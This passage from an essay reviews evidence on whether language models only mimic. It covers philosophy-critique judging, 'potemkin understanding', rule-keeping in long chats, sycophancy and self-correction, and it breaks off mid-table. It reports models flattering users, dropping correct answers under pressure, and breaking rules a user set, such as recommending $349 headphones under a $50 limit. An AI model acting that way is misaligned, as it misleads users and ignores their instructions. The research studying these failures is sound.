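2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 only reports what somebody believes, so the "ought" in it doesn't stop the argument from starting with pure facts. A person who thinks there are no moral duties can still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one, just as "Tom believes that the Earth is flat" can be true even though the Earth is round.

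A better critique targets premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, and someone who denies all moral duties can't accept it once they know what she thinks about Bertie. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and gave the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Readers can see that the second critique is much better without settling the is–ought question, even though premise 2 would arguably have no moral consequences if the aunt only had beliefs about the weather.

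Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. It correctly noted that premise 1 describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content" and called this a well-known fallacy. The objection that an argument smuggles in an "ought" is the standard reply to arguments of this kind, and it is often right. It is wrong here because premise 1 describes a belief, as the model had already noted, and a mimic would be expected to make exactly this mistake.

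It was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes in the dataset, so it doesn't tell us how often the model goes wrong. Cooper and colleagues measure that by comparing critiques of the same position in pairs. If h₁ and h₂ are the human overall scores, then

loss = 0 if the model ranks the two critiques in the same order as the human, and |h₁ − h₂| if it doesn't.

They average this penalty over the pairs for each position, then over positions. By Cooper's ratings, the penalty for preferring the wrong critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is a full point, while the penalty for preferring a critique rated 0.30 to one rated 0.35 is only 0.05.

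A judge that ranked critiques at random had an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5 did best with 0.080, followed by o3-pro with 0.083 and Opus 4.1 with 0.090, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.158. Random guessing gets half the comparisons wrong, so the average gap between two critiques must be about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore got roughly 23% of comparisons wrong, weighted by the size of the gap. It also came first on a second measure, which compares the model's individual ratings with the human ones, not just the rankings.

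These scores are clearly better than chance, and more capable models generally did better. But they are weaker evidence of philosophical judgement than they look. Cooper and colleagues warn that their own long critiques are almost always strong, while the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. A judge could therefore score fairly well by recognising the style, which a mimic should be good at.

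Extended written reasoning made little difference. In ten comparisons between versions of a model with and without it, the version with reasoning did better six times and worse three times, and no difference exceeded 0.015, which is within the margin of error. For Claude Sonnet 4, the loss rose from 0.098 to 0.112 with reasoning. Written reasoning had made a large difference, however, when Qwen translated English into an invented language of digits, where each step follows a stated rule.

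Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well to conceptual questions. They also found that worked examples in the prompt can make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia. So the models may have been able to judge some of these arguments better than they did by default.

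### Defining a concept without being able to apply it

The mimicry account also predicts that models should be better at defining concepts than at using them, because textbooks contain the definitions but not new cases. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. They then asked it to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, and it chose one that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it said no.

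Mancoridis and colleagues define the problem in terms of exams. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives every possible example or definition a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't, and the correct interpretation is f\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define haiku incorrectly and write them incorrectly. A small set of questions S is therefore enough to test people, as long as any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. Such a set is called a keystone. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its f still differs from f\*.

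They used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, write its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The last column of the table shows how often a model's judgement of its own example, made in a separate conversation, contradicted what it had set out to write.

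| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

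Mancoridis and colleagues report higher figures for classification, with an overall "potemkin rate" of 55%, because they doubled the error rates so that 100% stands for random guessing. The table shows the rates before doubling, including in the last column. A model that only remembered definitions would get about half of the classifications wrong, and these models got a bit over a quarter wrong. The models could evidently use the concepts to some extent, but much less reliably than their definitions suggest.

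DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in the table trained to reason at length before answering. It hardly ever contradicted itself, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so at a rate of only about 2%. But R1 still got half of the edits wrong.

The claim that no human would show this pattern is less certain. It assumes that a person who can define a concept can also apply it, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with a bad plan because of what one has already spent on it) but still fail to spot it in a story. Some of the examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled these examples, and some of their labels are probably open to dispute.

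Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and their rhyme example is a good one. They also tried a harder initial test, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. Their main conclusion, which seems right, is that a correct definition in an exam is good evidence that a student understands a concept but much weaker evidence that a model does. The error rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models have since replaced all of them.

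### Arguing with models

Philosophers who have used models for their own work provide less controlled evidence, but it covers longer arguments and newer models. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers, some of whom tried GPT-4 during the interview. None thought that models could reliably help with the substantive part of their work. Interviewees called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". The models were easy to talk into contradictions, and when a philosopher pointed out a problem, they apologised and offered a correction that didn't really address it. The interviewees said that a good philosophical partner listens charitably but also takes risks and is curious about the problem, whereas the models answered questions but hardly ever asked any.

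These complaints fit poorly with the idea that models imitate philosophers. Philosophers take sides in nearly everything they write, so an imitation of their prose should be full of opinions. The blandness more likely comes from post-training, which rewards responses that people rate highly. The models may have been imitating a polite assistant, or developers may have trained them not to take sides.

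After the philosopher Talbot Brewer compared chatbots to parrots in an essay, a reader passed on ChatGPT's reply. In *When the Parrot Talks Back, Part One*, Brewer (2025) found the exchange witty and inventive, and thought some of the output was hard to explain on the parrot account. But he also found ChatGPT adept at flattery and highly unreliable as a source of information. It wrote that it intended to "serve reflection", but soon afterwards wrote that it couldn't carry out any intention beyond a single thread of messages.

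Brewer began to doubt the parrot account when an early Bing chatbot moved from small talk to declarations of love so quickly that it seemed unlike human writing about love. A defender of the account asked whether Brewer had never heard of *Romeo and Juliet*. The reply shows how easy it is to find a precedent for almost any output once it has appeared.

By 2026, at least some models were disputing users' arguments. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026) in *Ravens and robots*, used OpenAI's Deep Research to discuss a paradox from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe fits the second statement, so it seems that seeing one should make us slightly more confident that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written about the paradox accept this conclusion. Quiggin objected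 that in a world with one raven and one shoe, whose colours are independent, the shoe's colour gives no information about the raven's.

Whether Quiggin is right depends on how someone came to look at the shoe. Suppose the raven and the shoe are each equally likely to be black or white. If someone looks at the shoe and it is white, the chance that the raven is black is still 1/2. But suppose they pick at random from whatever white things there are, and get the shoe. If the raven is black, this happens half the time, because the shoe only has to be white. If the raven is white, it happens a quarter of the time, because the shoe has to be white and they have to pick it instead of the raven. The chance that the raven is black therefore rises to 2/3. This fits Quiggin's eventual view that the paradox comes from trying to derive probabilities without any model of the world.

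Deep Research defended the mainstream position vigorously, pointed out that the statistician I. J. Good had made a more complicated version of the objection in the 1960s, and forced Quiggin to refine the argument. This seems to conflict with the claim in Beran's *Alone Together* that conversations with ChatGPT involve no friction or productive conflict, though Beran leaves open what future chatbots could do. But Deep Research eventually agreed with Quiggin, which Quiggin says is usual with language models. One conversation can't show whether the argument persuaded it or it gave in to flatter Quiggin.

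Some philosophers have gone further and let a model do most of the writing. In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein describes acting like the heavy-handed supervisor of a PhD student. Goldstein supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Later that month the journal banned such articles, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

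The article is good evidence that a model can write publishable philosophy under expert supervision, but weaker evidence that it can tell a good argument from a bad one, since Goldstein did much of that judging. In the counterexample game, nobody threw out the bad counterexamples, and the definitions stopped improving after two rounds.

Editors mostly see papers that had less supervision. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco wrote that submissions that seem AI-written tend to go on for pages saying very little. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace for *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen while "the underlying argument isn't quite there". Both descriptions match the 95-word definitions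 rather well. But editors' impressions are probably too negative, because a good paper written with a model may not look suspicious to anyone.

Philosophers also disagree about how much of their work requires more than mimicry. Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, calls AI "statistical aggregation software" and asks how it could help anyone understand beauty or obligation when it can't feel or care about anything. In a reply, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero argues that much philosophy consists of trying out objections to a view, then variants of the view, until something works. Jimenez-Cordero considers this largely mechanical and expects AI to become superhuman at it. The counterexample game closely resembles this process, but Opus 4.5 was not superhuman at the game because most of the objections it produced were bad, though it could produce as many as anybody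 wanted.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students, and suggests improving them by having philosophers grade one generation of models, which would then grade the next. The proposal relies on recognising good philosophy usually being easier than producing it. That may be true of people, but it was less true of Opus 4.5, which accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the philosophers did. Models trained by a lenient grader would learn its low standards.

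*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that records the premises of each argument and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so that later work can challenge either. It can also check formal arguments with the proof checker Lean. Lean would have accepted the argument about Aunt Dahlia, because the conclusion follows from the premises. A person or model would still have to notice that premise 2 introduces the "ought".

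The first *AI Philosophy Competition*, which closed to entries on 31 October 2026, may offer a better comparison of current models. A model must have written most of each essay, and entrants must explain how they produced it, which should make it easier to tell how much the human contributed. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

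## Keeping track and holding a position in long conversations

In the counterexample game, models often undid earlier repairs even when they could see every previous move. Assistants face a similar problem in ordinary use. They have to stick to a request made twenty messages ago, and they shouldn't abandon a correct answer just because somebody objects.

### What the model receives at each turn

When a user sends a message, a program puts the whole conversation into one long text, with the developer's instructions at the top and markers that show who wrote what. The model then continues this text with a reply. After the user's third message, each token of the reply comes from

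p(next token | message 1, reply 1, message 2, reply 2, message 3, reply so far)

The model's parameters don't change during the conversation, so it can take earlier messages into account only if they are in the text it is given. Programs usually store the activations for the earlier text to save time, but recomputing them would give essentially the same result.

This is enough to make a conversation coherent. If the model called a character Ines in its first reply, the name is part of its input when it writes its fifth. A new conversation starts without the name. Some products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, but the model receives the notes as more text.

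Mistakes persist in the same way. If the model writes that a train leaves at 9:40 when the user's timetable has 9:14, both times are in the input for every later reply. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's earlier replies matter. They replaced all of the model's replies in finished conversations, except the last, with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. On tasks with a right answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the same conversation can give different results when run twice. But if the changes were pure chance, about as many answers should have got worse as got better.

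Repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of the original reply worked just as well, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the text. Removing earlier replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that involve writing commands for other software, but lowered scores by 13 points on programming tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code.

### Remembering a commitment and applying it

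Suppose a user planning a dinner mentions that Omar is allergic to walnuts, and the model promises to leave walnuts out of everything. After ten messages about music and seating, the user asks for a dessert. A model that can apply its promise, not just repeat it when asked, suggests brownies without walnuts, even though nobody has mentioned nuts for a while. The user then writes, "Come on, everybody likes walnuts in brownies." The model should still advise against walnuts, because the user has given no reason to think Omar can eat them. But if the user writes that Omar has cancelled, the model should drop the rule.

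A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, built a test called StateTrack-Bench to separate remembering a rule from applying it. Each conversation introduces one lasting rule, such as always answering in exactly three bullet points, and then moves on to related requests that don't repeat it. Just before the test, the researchers make two copies of the conversation. In one copy, the model gets the user's next request, and b is 1 if its reply follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't. In the other, they ask the model to restate the rule, and r is 1 if it can. The gap between recall and compliance is then

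gap = (conversations with r = 1 and b = 0) / (all conversations tested)

Because the copies are separate, the question about the rule can't remind the model to follow it.

They tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 125 tests per model. A reply passed only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked. The last column of the table shows how many failures came from a model that could still state the rule.

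| Model | Passed overall | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Failures | Could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

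Most models hardly got worse between turn 3 and turn 12. In 70 of the 79 failures, or 88.6%, the model could still state the rule. Gemini accounts for more than half of the failures, but the figure is still 84.4% without it. In one example, GPT-5.4 had a rule never to recommend anything over $50, and eight turns later it recommended $349 headphones.

The 88.6% probably overstates how often models break rules they remember, because a reply that followed the rule but did the current task badly also counted as a failure. Zhu and Yuan scored the two parts separately for another 70 replies. Of these, 30 failed, but only 13 broke the rule, and the model could state the rule in 3 of those 13 cases. The recall question can also miss a rule the model remembers, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 once followed a rule while refusing to state it.

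A further check on six models, without Gemini, is more convincing because it scored only whether the reply followed the rule. At turn 50, the models broke the rule in 7 of 72 replies, but they could still state it in all seven cases. Five of the seven failures involved counting something in the reply, such as its words. A model that can state the required number of words but gets the number wrong has miscounted, rather than forgotten or ignored the rule. Most people would also miscount if they had to write a paragraph of exactly 80 words without going back over it.

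Whether models get worse over longer conversations is less clear. In a pilot with three models and 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4 passed 82.5% of tests at turn 50, compared with 96% at turn 12 in the main test. Gemini fell from 54% to 32.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 100% to 95%. But in the six-model check, GPT-5.4 broke one rule out of twelve at both turn 12 and turn 50. With samples this small, one or two replies can create or hide a trend.

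Applying a commitment is harder when the user never stated it as a rule. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who complains about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for easy flowers to keep at home. Lilies are a natural suggestion, but they are toxic to cats. Across tasks of this and other kinds, the best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. This figure doesn't show how often it would succeed in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the 209 tasks from 1,340 partly for their difficulty, and a task can have up to 176 requirements.

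Models seem good at dropping a rule when the user cancels or changes it. In 35 such conversations, Zhu and Yuan found only one reply that still followed the old rule. When they inserted a reminder that wrongly listed the old rule as active, 26 of 35 replies followed it. When the reminder gave the new rule, no replies followed the old one.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

The best-known result about long conversations comes from an older paper, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models did well when given in a single message and revealed them over several messages. One is a school problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the rate, the target and finally the melting in later messages.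 Given only the rate and the target, a model may well answer three hours. Once it learns about the melting, it has to subtract 8 snowballs an hour, leaving a gain of 12, and change the answer to five hours.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were an average of 39% lower when models got a task in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they got the same pieces as a list in one message, so splitting up the task hadn't lost much information.

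Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether models had become less able or just less consistent. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the tasks, but their scores varied widely from one run to the next. They tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and then build on those answers when the real details arrived. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as that of the others.

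*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the failure to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of ability. This is plausible for Jay's snowballs, since nobody told the model that more details were coming. But it doesn't fully excuse the failure, because the first message doesn't include enough information to answer the question, and a sensible person would ask for the rest.

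Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on more recent models, and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10–20%. Li and colleagues used the same kinds of task in the experiment with "Acknowledged". GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

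### Pressure to give up a correct answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. One form is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model got one right, they responded with eight challenges in random order, such as asking whether it was sure, suggesting a wrong answer, calling the response stupid, or writing that most people disagreed.

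Eight of the nine models resisted pressure better than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The comparison used a score that gives each answer less than half the weight of the one before, so a mistake lowers the score more than all later mistakes combined. By the simpler measure of average accuracy under pressure, only seven did better, because DeepSeek-R1 averaged 89.9% and GPT-4o averaged 91.3%.

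Reasoning models differed more than this comparison suggests. GPT-5.1 gave up a correct answer at some point on 33 of 578 questions, or about 6%. Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664, or 52%, although it had the highest accuracy before the challenges began. It often returned to the right answer later. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, while claiming to be an expert without offering an alternative was the least effective overall.

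Models generally hold their positions less well under more pressure. *SPINE* (2026) found that every model it tested gave up correct positions more often as the conversation went on. *FIGS* (2026) describes these conversations as nearly continuous cross-examination for up to 25 turns, which few users would keep up.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) examines how models' positions change in response to philosophical arguments. For example, a model first agrees that its commitment to avoiding harm is stable. The user then cites Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness to argue that such a commitment is just a story told afterwards about competing processes. After a second argument, the researchers check whether the model has moved back toward its original position. Llama 3.3 70B moved back in 47% of cases and Mistral Small 3.1 in 51%. Nemotron 3 Super moved back in only 12% and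 moved further away in 32%.

These figures understate Nemotron's ability to recover. A model can move back only if it first gave way, and Nemotron gave way in just 24% of cases, so it recovered in about half of the cases where it could. In the example Au and Noronha give, the second argument, which they call a counter-argument, actually supports the first. The user cites Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is a matter of degree, and asks whether the model should now revise its position entirely. "Recovery" in that case means resisting a second argument for changing position, rather than responding to an argument for the original view.

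### Telling reasons from insistence

Neither study can show whether a model yields to reasons or to insistence. The eight challenges in the multiple-choice study contain no arguments about the question, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score for consistency. The philosophical challenges do contain arguments, but Au and Noronha didn't mark which ones should change a reasonable person's mind. Two human raters often disagreed about whether a model had yielded at all, with a kappa of only 0.40.

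A better test varies reasons and pressure separately. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, do this with four versions of the same case. Suppose a model has to judge how likely it is that a patient needs antibiotics. It gives 40% to begin with, 75% after a relevant lab result, 55% after a manager urges treatment without adding any facts, and 80% after both. Then

effect of evidence = ½[(75 − 40) + (80 − 55)] = 30 points

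effect of pressure = ½[(55 − 40) + (80 − 75)] = 10 points

If the researchers had compared only the first and last versions, they would have seen a 40-point rise without knowing what caused it. Guo and Cui tried the design on small open models and found that many of the differences between models depended on how they asked the question. Telling a model to resist pressure sometimes made it move in the opposite direction, which also isn't good judgement.

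*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses three different answers: the model's original answer, one supported by a supplied document, and one the user insists on. Keeping the original answer despite the document counts as stubbornness, adopting the user's answer counts as giving in to pressure, and adopting the document's answer counts as updating on the evidence.

Tests like these matter because a model can look less sycophantic by being harder to persuade of anything. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added claims to factual questions and varied who made them. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a credible source such as a textbook gave the answer, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model was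 initially wrong and the suggested answer was right, so Opus 5 was often ignoring correct answers.

Warning models in their prompts against deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources. In open models, switching off a small set of parameters that support sycophancy also weakened responses to reliable corrections. These findings suggest that sycophancy and reasonable changes of mind rely partly on the same mechanism.

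In *SPINE*, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra gave up correct positions least often among the commercial models, so Sonnet 5's 78% doesn't mean it gives in easily everywhere. *SPINE* uses questions with false assumptions and unethical requests, where the correct position may be easier to recognise than the right option in a hard multiple-choice question.

### How these results bear on mimicry

The surface-statistics account predicts that a wrong answer is more likely to reappear once it is in the text, whoever wrote it. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something close to this. When users disagreed with short factual answers, almost all of the effect came from mentioning a wrong answer, and very little came from saying that the model was wrong. This also explains why suggesting a specific answer worked so well in the multiple-choice study.

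But Shapira and colleagues found that models adopted the same wrong answer more often when the prompt gave a higher past accuracy for its source. Only that percentage changed between prompts, so the models must have used it to decide how much weight to give the claim. An account based only on which tokens occur together doesn't predict this. We would expect it if models imitate people, who trust reliable sources more, but also if models weigh evidence, so the result doesn't show which of those accounts is right.

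The mimicry account also predicts that models will be better at stating rules than at applying them. A model can state a rule by copying it from the transcript, but to apply the rule it has to work out what the rule implies for a new request. The expensive headphones and the lilies are the kind of mistakes one would expect from mimicry, since well-known headphones often cost more than $50 and lists of flowers often include lilies. But the account doesn't predict how rarely most models made such mistakes in StateTrack-Bench. Six of the seven models passed at least 90% of the tests, even though the later messages shared almost no words with the rules. The account also doesn't predict that models would stop following a cancelled rule in 34 of 35 conversations while the old rule was still in the text.

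The tendency to build on earlier errors fits nearly every account. People who write that Jay needs three hours usually carry on as if that were true, so a system that imitates human writing would do the same. A system that reasons from the whole transcript would also go wrong if the transcript contained an error it didn't notice.

If sycophancy came from imitating a flatterer, it should weaken when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see their answers, and checked separately that the models understood this. The user's false belief affected the answers about as much as before. This counts against the idea that models agree with users to win approval in the moment, though a habit learned from ratings during post-training could persist even when the user can't see the answer.

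Human text contains many examples of people standing firm under pressure and of people giving in. The claim that models imitate people therefore doesn't by itself predict that GPT-5.1 would give up 6% of its correct answers and Claude 4.5 would give up 52%. Both models surely learned from much of the same public text, so the difference probably comes mostly from their post-training.

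## Finding and correcting its own mistakes

In intrinsic self-correction, a model has to find any mistake in its answer without outside hints. It receives only the question, its own answer and perhaps a general request to check it. In other settings, a user's objection can hint that something may be wrong. An error message from a program, or a search result that contradicts the answer, is a more reliable hint.

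*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model comments on its own attempt and then tries again. When models could use outside tools such as a search engine, their average accuracy rose on all six test sets. Without tools, it fell on five of the six, by as much as 19 points. This probably exaggerates the difference tools make, because Reflexion's inventors designed it for use with them. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer without outside help, raised average accuracy on all six. Models can therefore improve their answers without outside help, but a better score doesn't show that they found their mistakes.

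Correcting a mistake involves detecting that something is wrong, finding the faulty step, and fixing it. Suppose a model writes that a $40 shirt costs $10 after a 25% discount. It has to detect that $10 is too low, identify that it calculated the discount instead of the price, and subtract $10 from $40 to get $30.

On the mimicry account, the model has only learned what revision looks like. Human text contains many passages where someone writes "wait, that's not right" and then gives a different answer, and a request to check an answer makes such a passage more likely. The model can write one without having found an error. The account therefore predicts that the model will be about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one.

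### What a revision gains and loses

To test this prediction, researchers compare each answer before and after revision. Answers that stay right or stay wrong don't affect the score, so

change in accuracy = share turned from wrong to right − share turned from right to wrong

Turning some wrong answers into right ones isn't enough to refute the mimicry account. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and answers it again while ignoring its first answer. It will go from wrong to right with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, and from right to wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. The two probabilities are equal whatever the success rate. Changes from wrong to right are therefore evidence of self-correction only if they clearly outnumber changes from right to wrong.

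The best-known negative result is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023). *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) reports that Huang's team found models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback, and that critics pointed out some earlier successes had relied on access to the correct answers. If a program asks for a revision only when the answer is wrong, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so even random guessing would raise the score.

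Stav and colleagues asked five newer models to revise all their answers, right or wrong. The table compares results on logic puzzles with results on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Figures are percentages of the questions in each set.

| Model | Puzzles: wrong to right | Puzzles: right to wrong | Multiple choice: wrong to right | Multiple choice: right to wrong |
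|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.93 |

Whether a model can correct its own mistakes evidently depends a lot on the task. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its score therefore fell by only 0.5 points, as one would expect if it had just answered again. On the puzzles, it corrected 17.9% and spoiled none. Mistral corrected 32.5% of its puzzle answers and spoiled 2.1%, which raised its accuracy by 30.4 points, from about 35% to 65%.

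### Why checkable constraints help

The puzzles are satisfiability problems, in which the solver has to set switches so that every condition on a list holds. Suppose there are three switches and three conditions: A or B must be on, C must be on if A is on, and B and C can't both be on. A model that answers "all on" can check the list and find that the last condition fails. This also locates the error, because that condition involves only B and C. Turning C off would break the second condition, but turning B off satisfies all three.

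Twenty on/off switches have over a million possible settings, but testing one setting only requires checking it against each condition. A model can therefore be much better at checking an answer than at finding one. A right answer also passes every check, which is a reason to keep it.

For many multiple-choice questions, checking an answer is no easier than choosing one. A model that picked option C because it seemed the most plausible has to judge plausibility again with the same knowledge. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it is to verify answers in each part of BBEH. These ratings correlated with the average gain from revision at 0.65. Revision produced almost no gain, or a loss, on parts that called for little verification or reasoning, such as recommending films.

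The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked for a revision directly on the puzzles but asked for a written critique first on BBEH. The second pass also gave models another chance to work on each puzzle, so Mistral may have done better simply by working on them for longer. But if it had started afresh with a 65% chance of solving each puzzle, it would have failed on 35% of the puzzles it had already solved, or about 12% of all the puzzles. It changed only 2.1% from right to wrong. Some puzzles are easier than others, which would reduce the expected 12%, though probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

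Haiku's behaviour in the word game Codenames fits the mimicry account much better. In the game, one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When the researchers asked Haiku to reconsider its clues, it changed them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Someone who was really checking the clues would have kept the good ones. The other four models' scores rose, so language models don't do this in general.

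### Revising answers that were already right

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran similar tests on 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about short passages, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Llama 3.1 70B first answered 2,921 of 3,270 yes-or-no questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it corrected 122 and spoiled 159, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. It still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, changing 35% of its wrong answers and 5.4% of its right ones. If it had picked the same number of answers to change at random, it would have spoiled about 251 and corrected only 30.

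The crude version of the mimicry prediction is therefore false, since Llama's revisions did track its errors to some extent. But this doesn't show that Llama found the errors, because simply answering again would also change more of the wrong answers. A model's answers vary more on questions that are hard for it, and it gets more of those wrong. If Llama were only answering again, we would expect it to turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, and it corrected somewhat fewer than that.

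Zhang rewrites the accounting identity to show how the result depends on the model's starting point. If a is the model's initial accuracy, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × damage rate

where the repair rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. For Llama, this is 0.107 × 35% − 0.893 × 5.4%, or about −1.1 points. If the model had started at 60% accuracy with the same two rates, it would have gained 10.7 points. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy by revising even if it is just as good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because it has so few wrong answers left to repair.

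The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tried five versions on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. A neutral request lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers made more additional answers wrong than they corrected. Such an instruction, like a user's unexplained objection, suggests that the answer is wrong but gives no evidence about whether it is.

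### Detection, location and repair

Changes in accuracy don't show which part of self-correction goes wrong. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems each and kept the wrong solutions. Li then asked each model, in separate prompts, whether its solution was correct and whether it could check the solution and fix any errors. In another test, Li asked each model to locate the error, then gave it that location as a hint.

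| Model | Right at first | Errors detected | Errors repaired | Errors repaired with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
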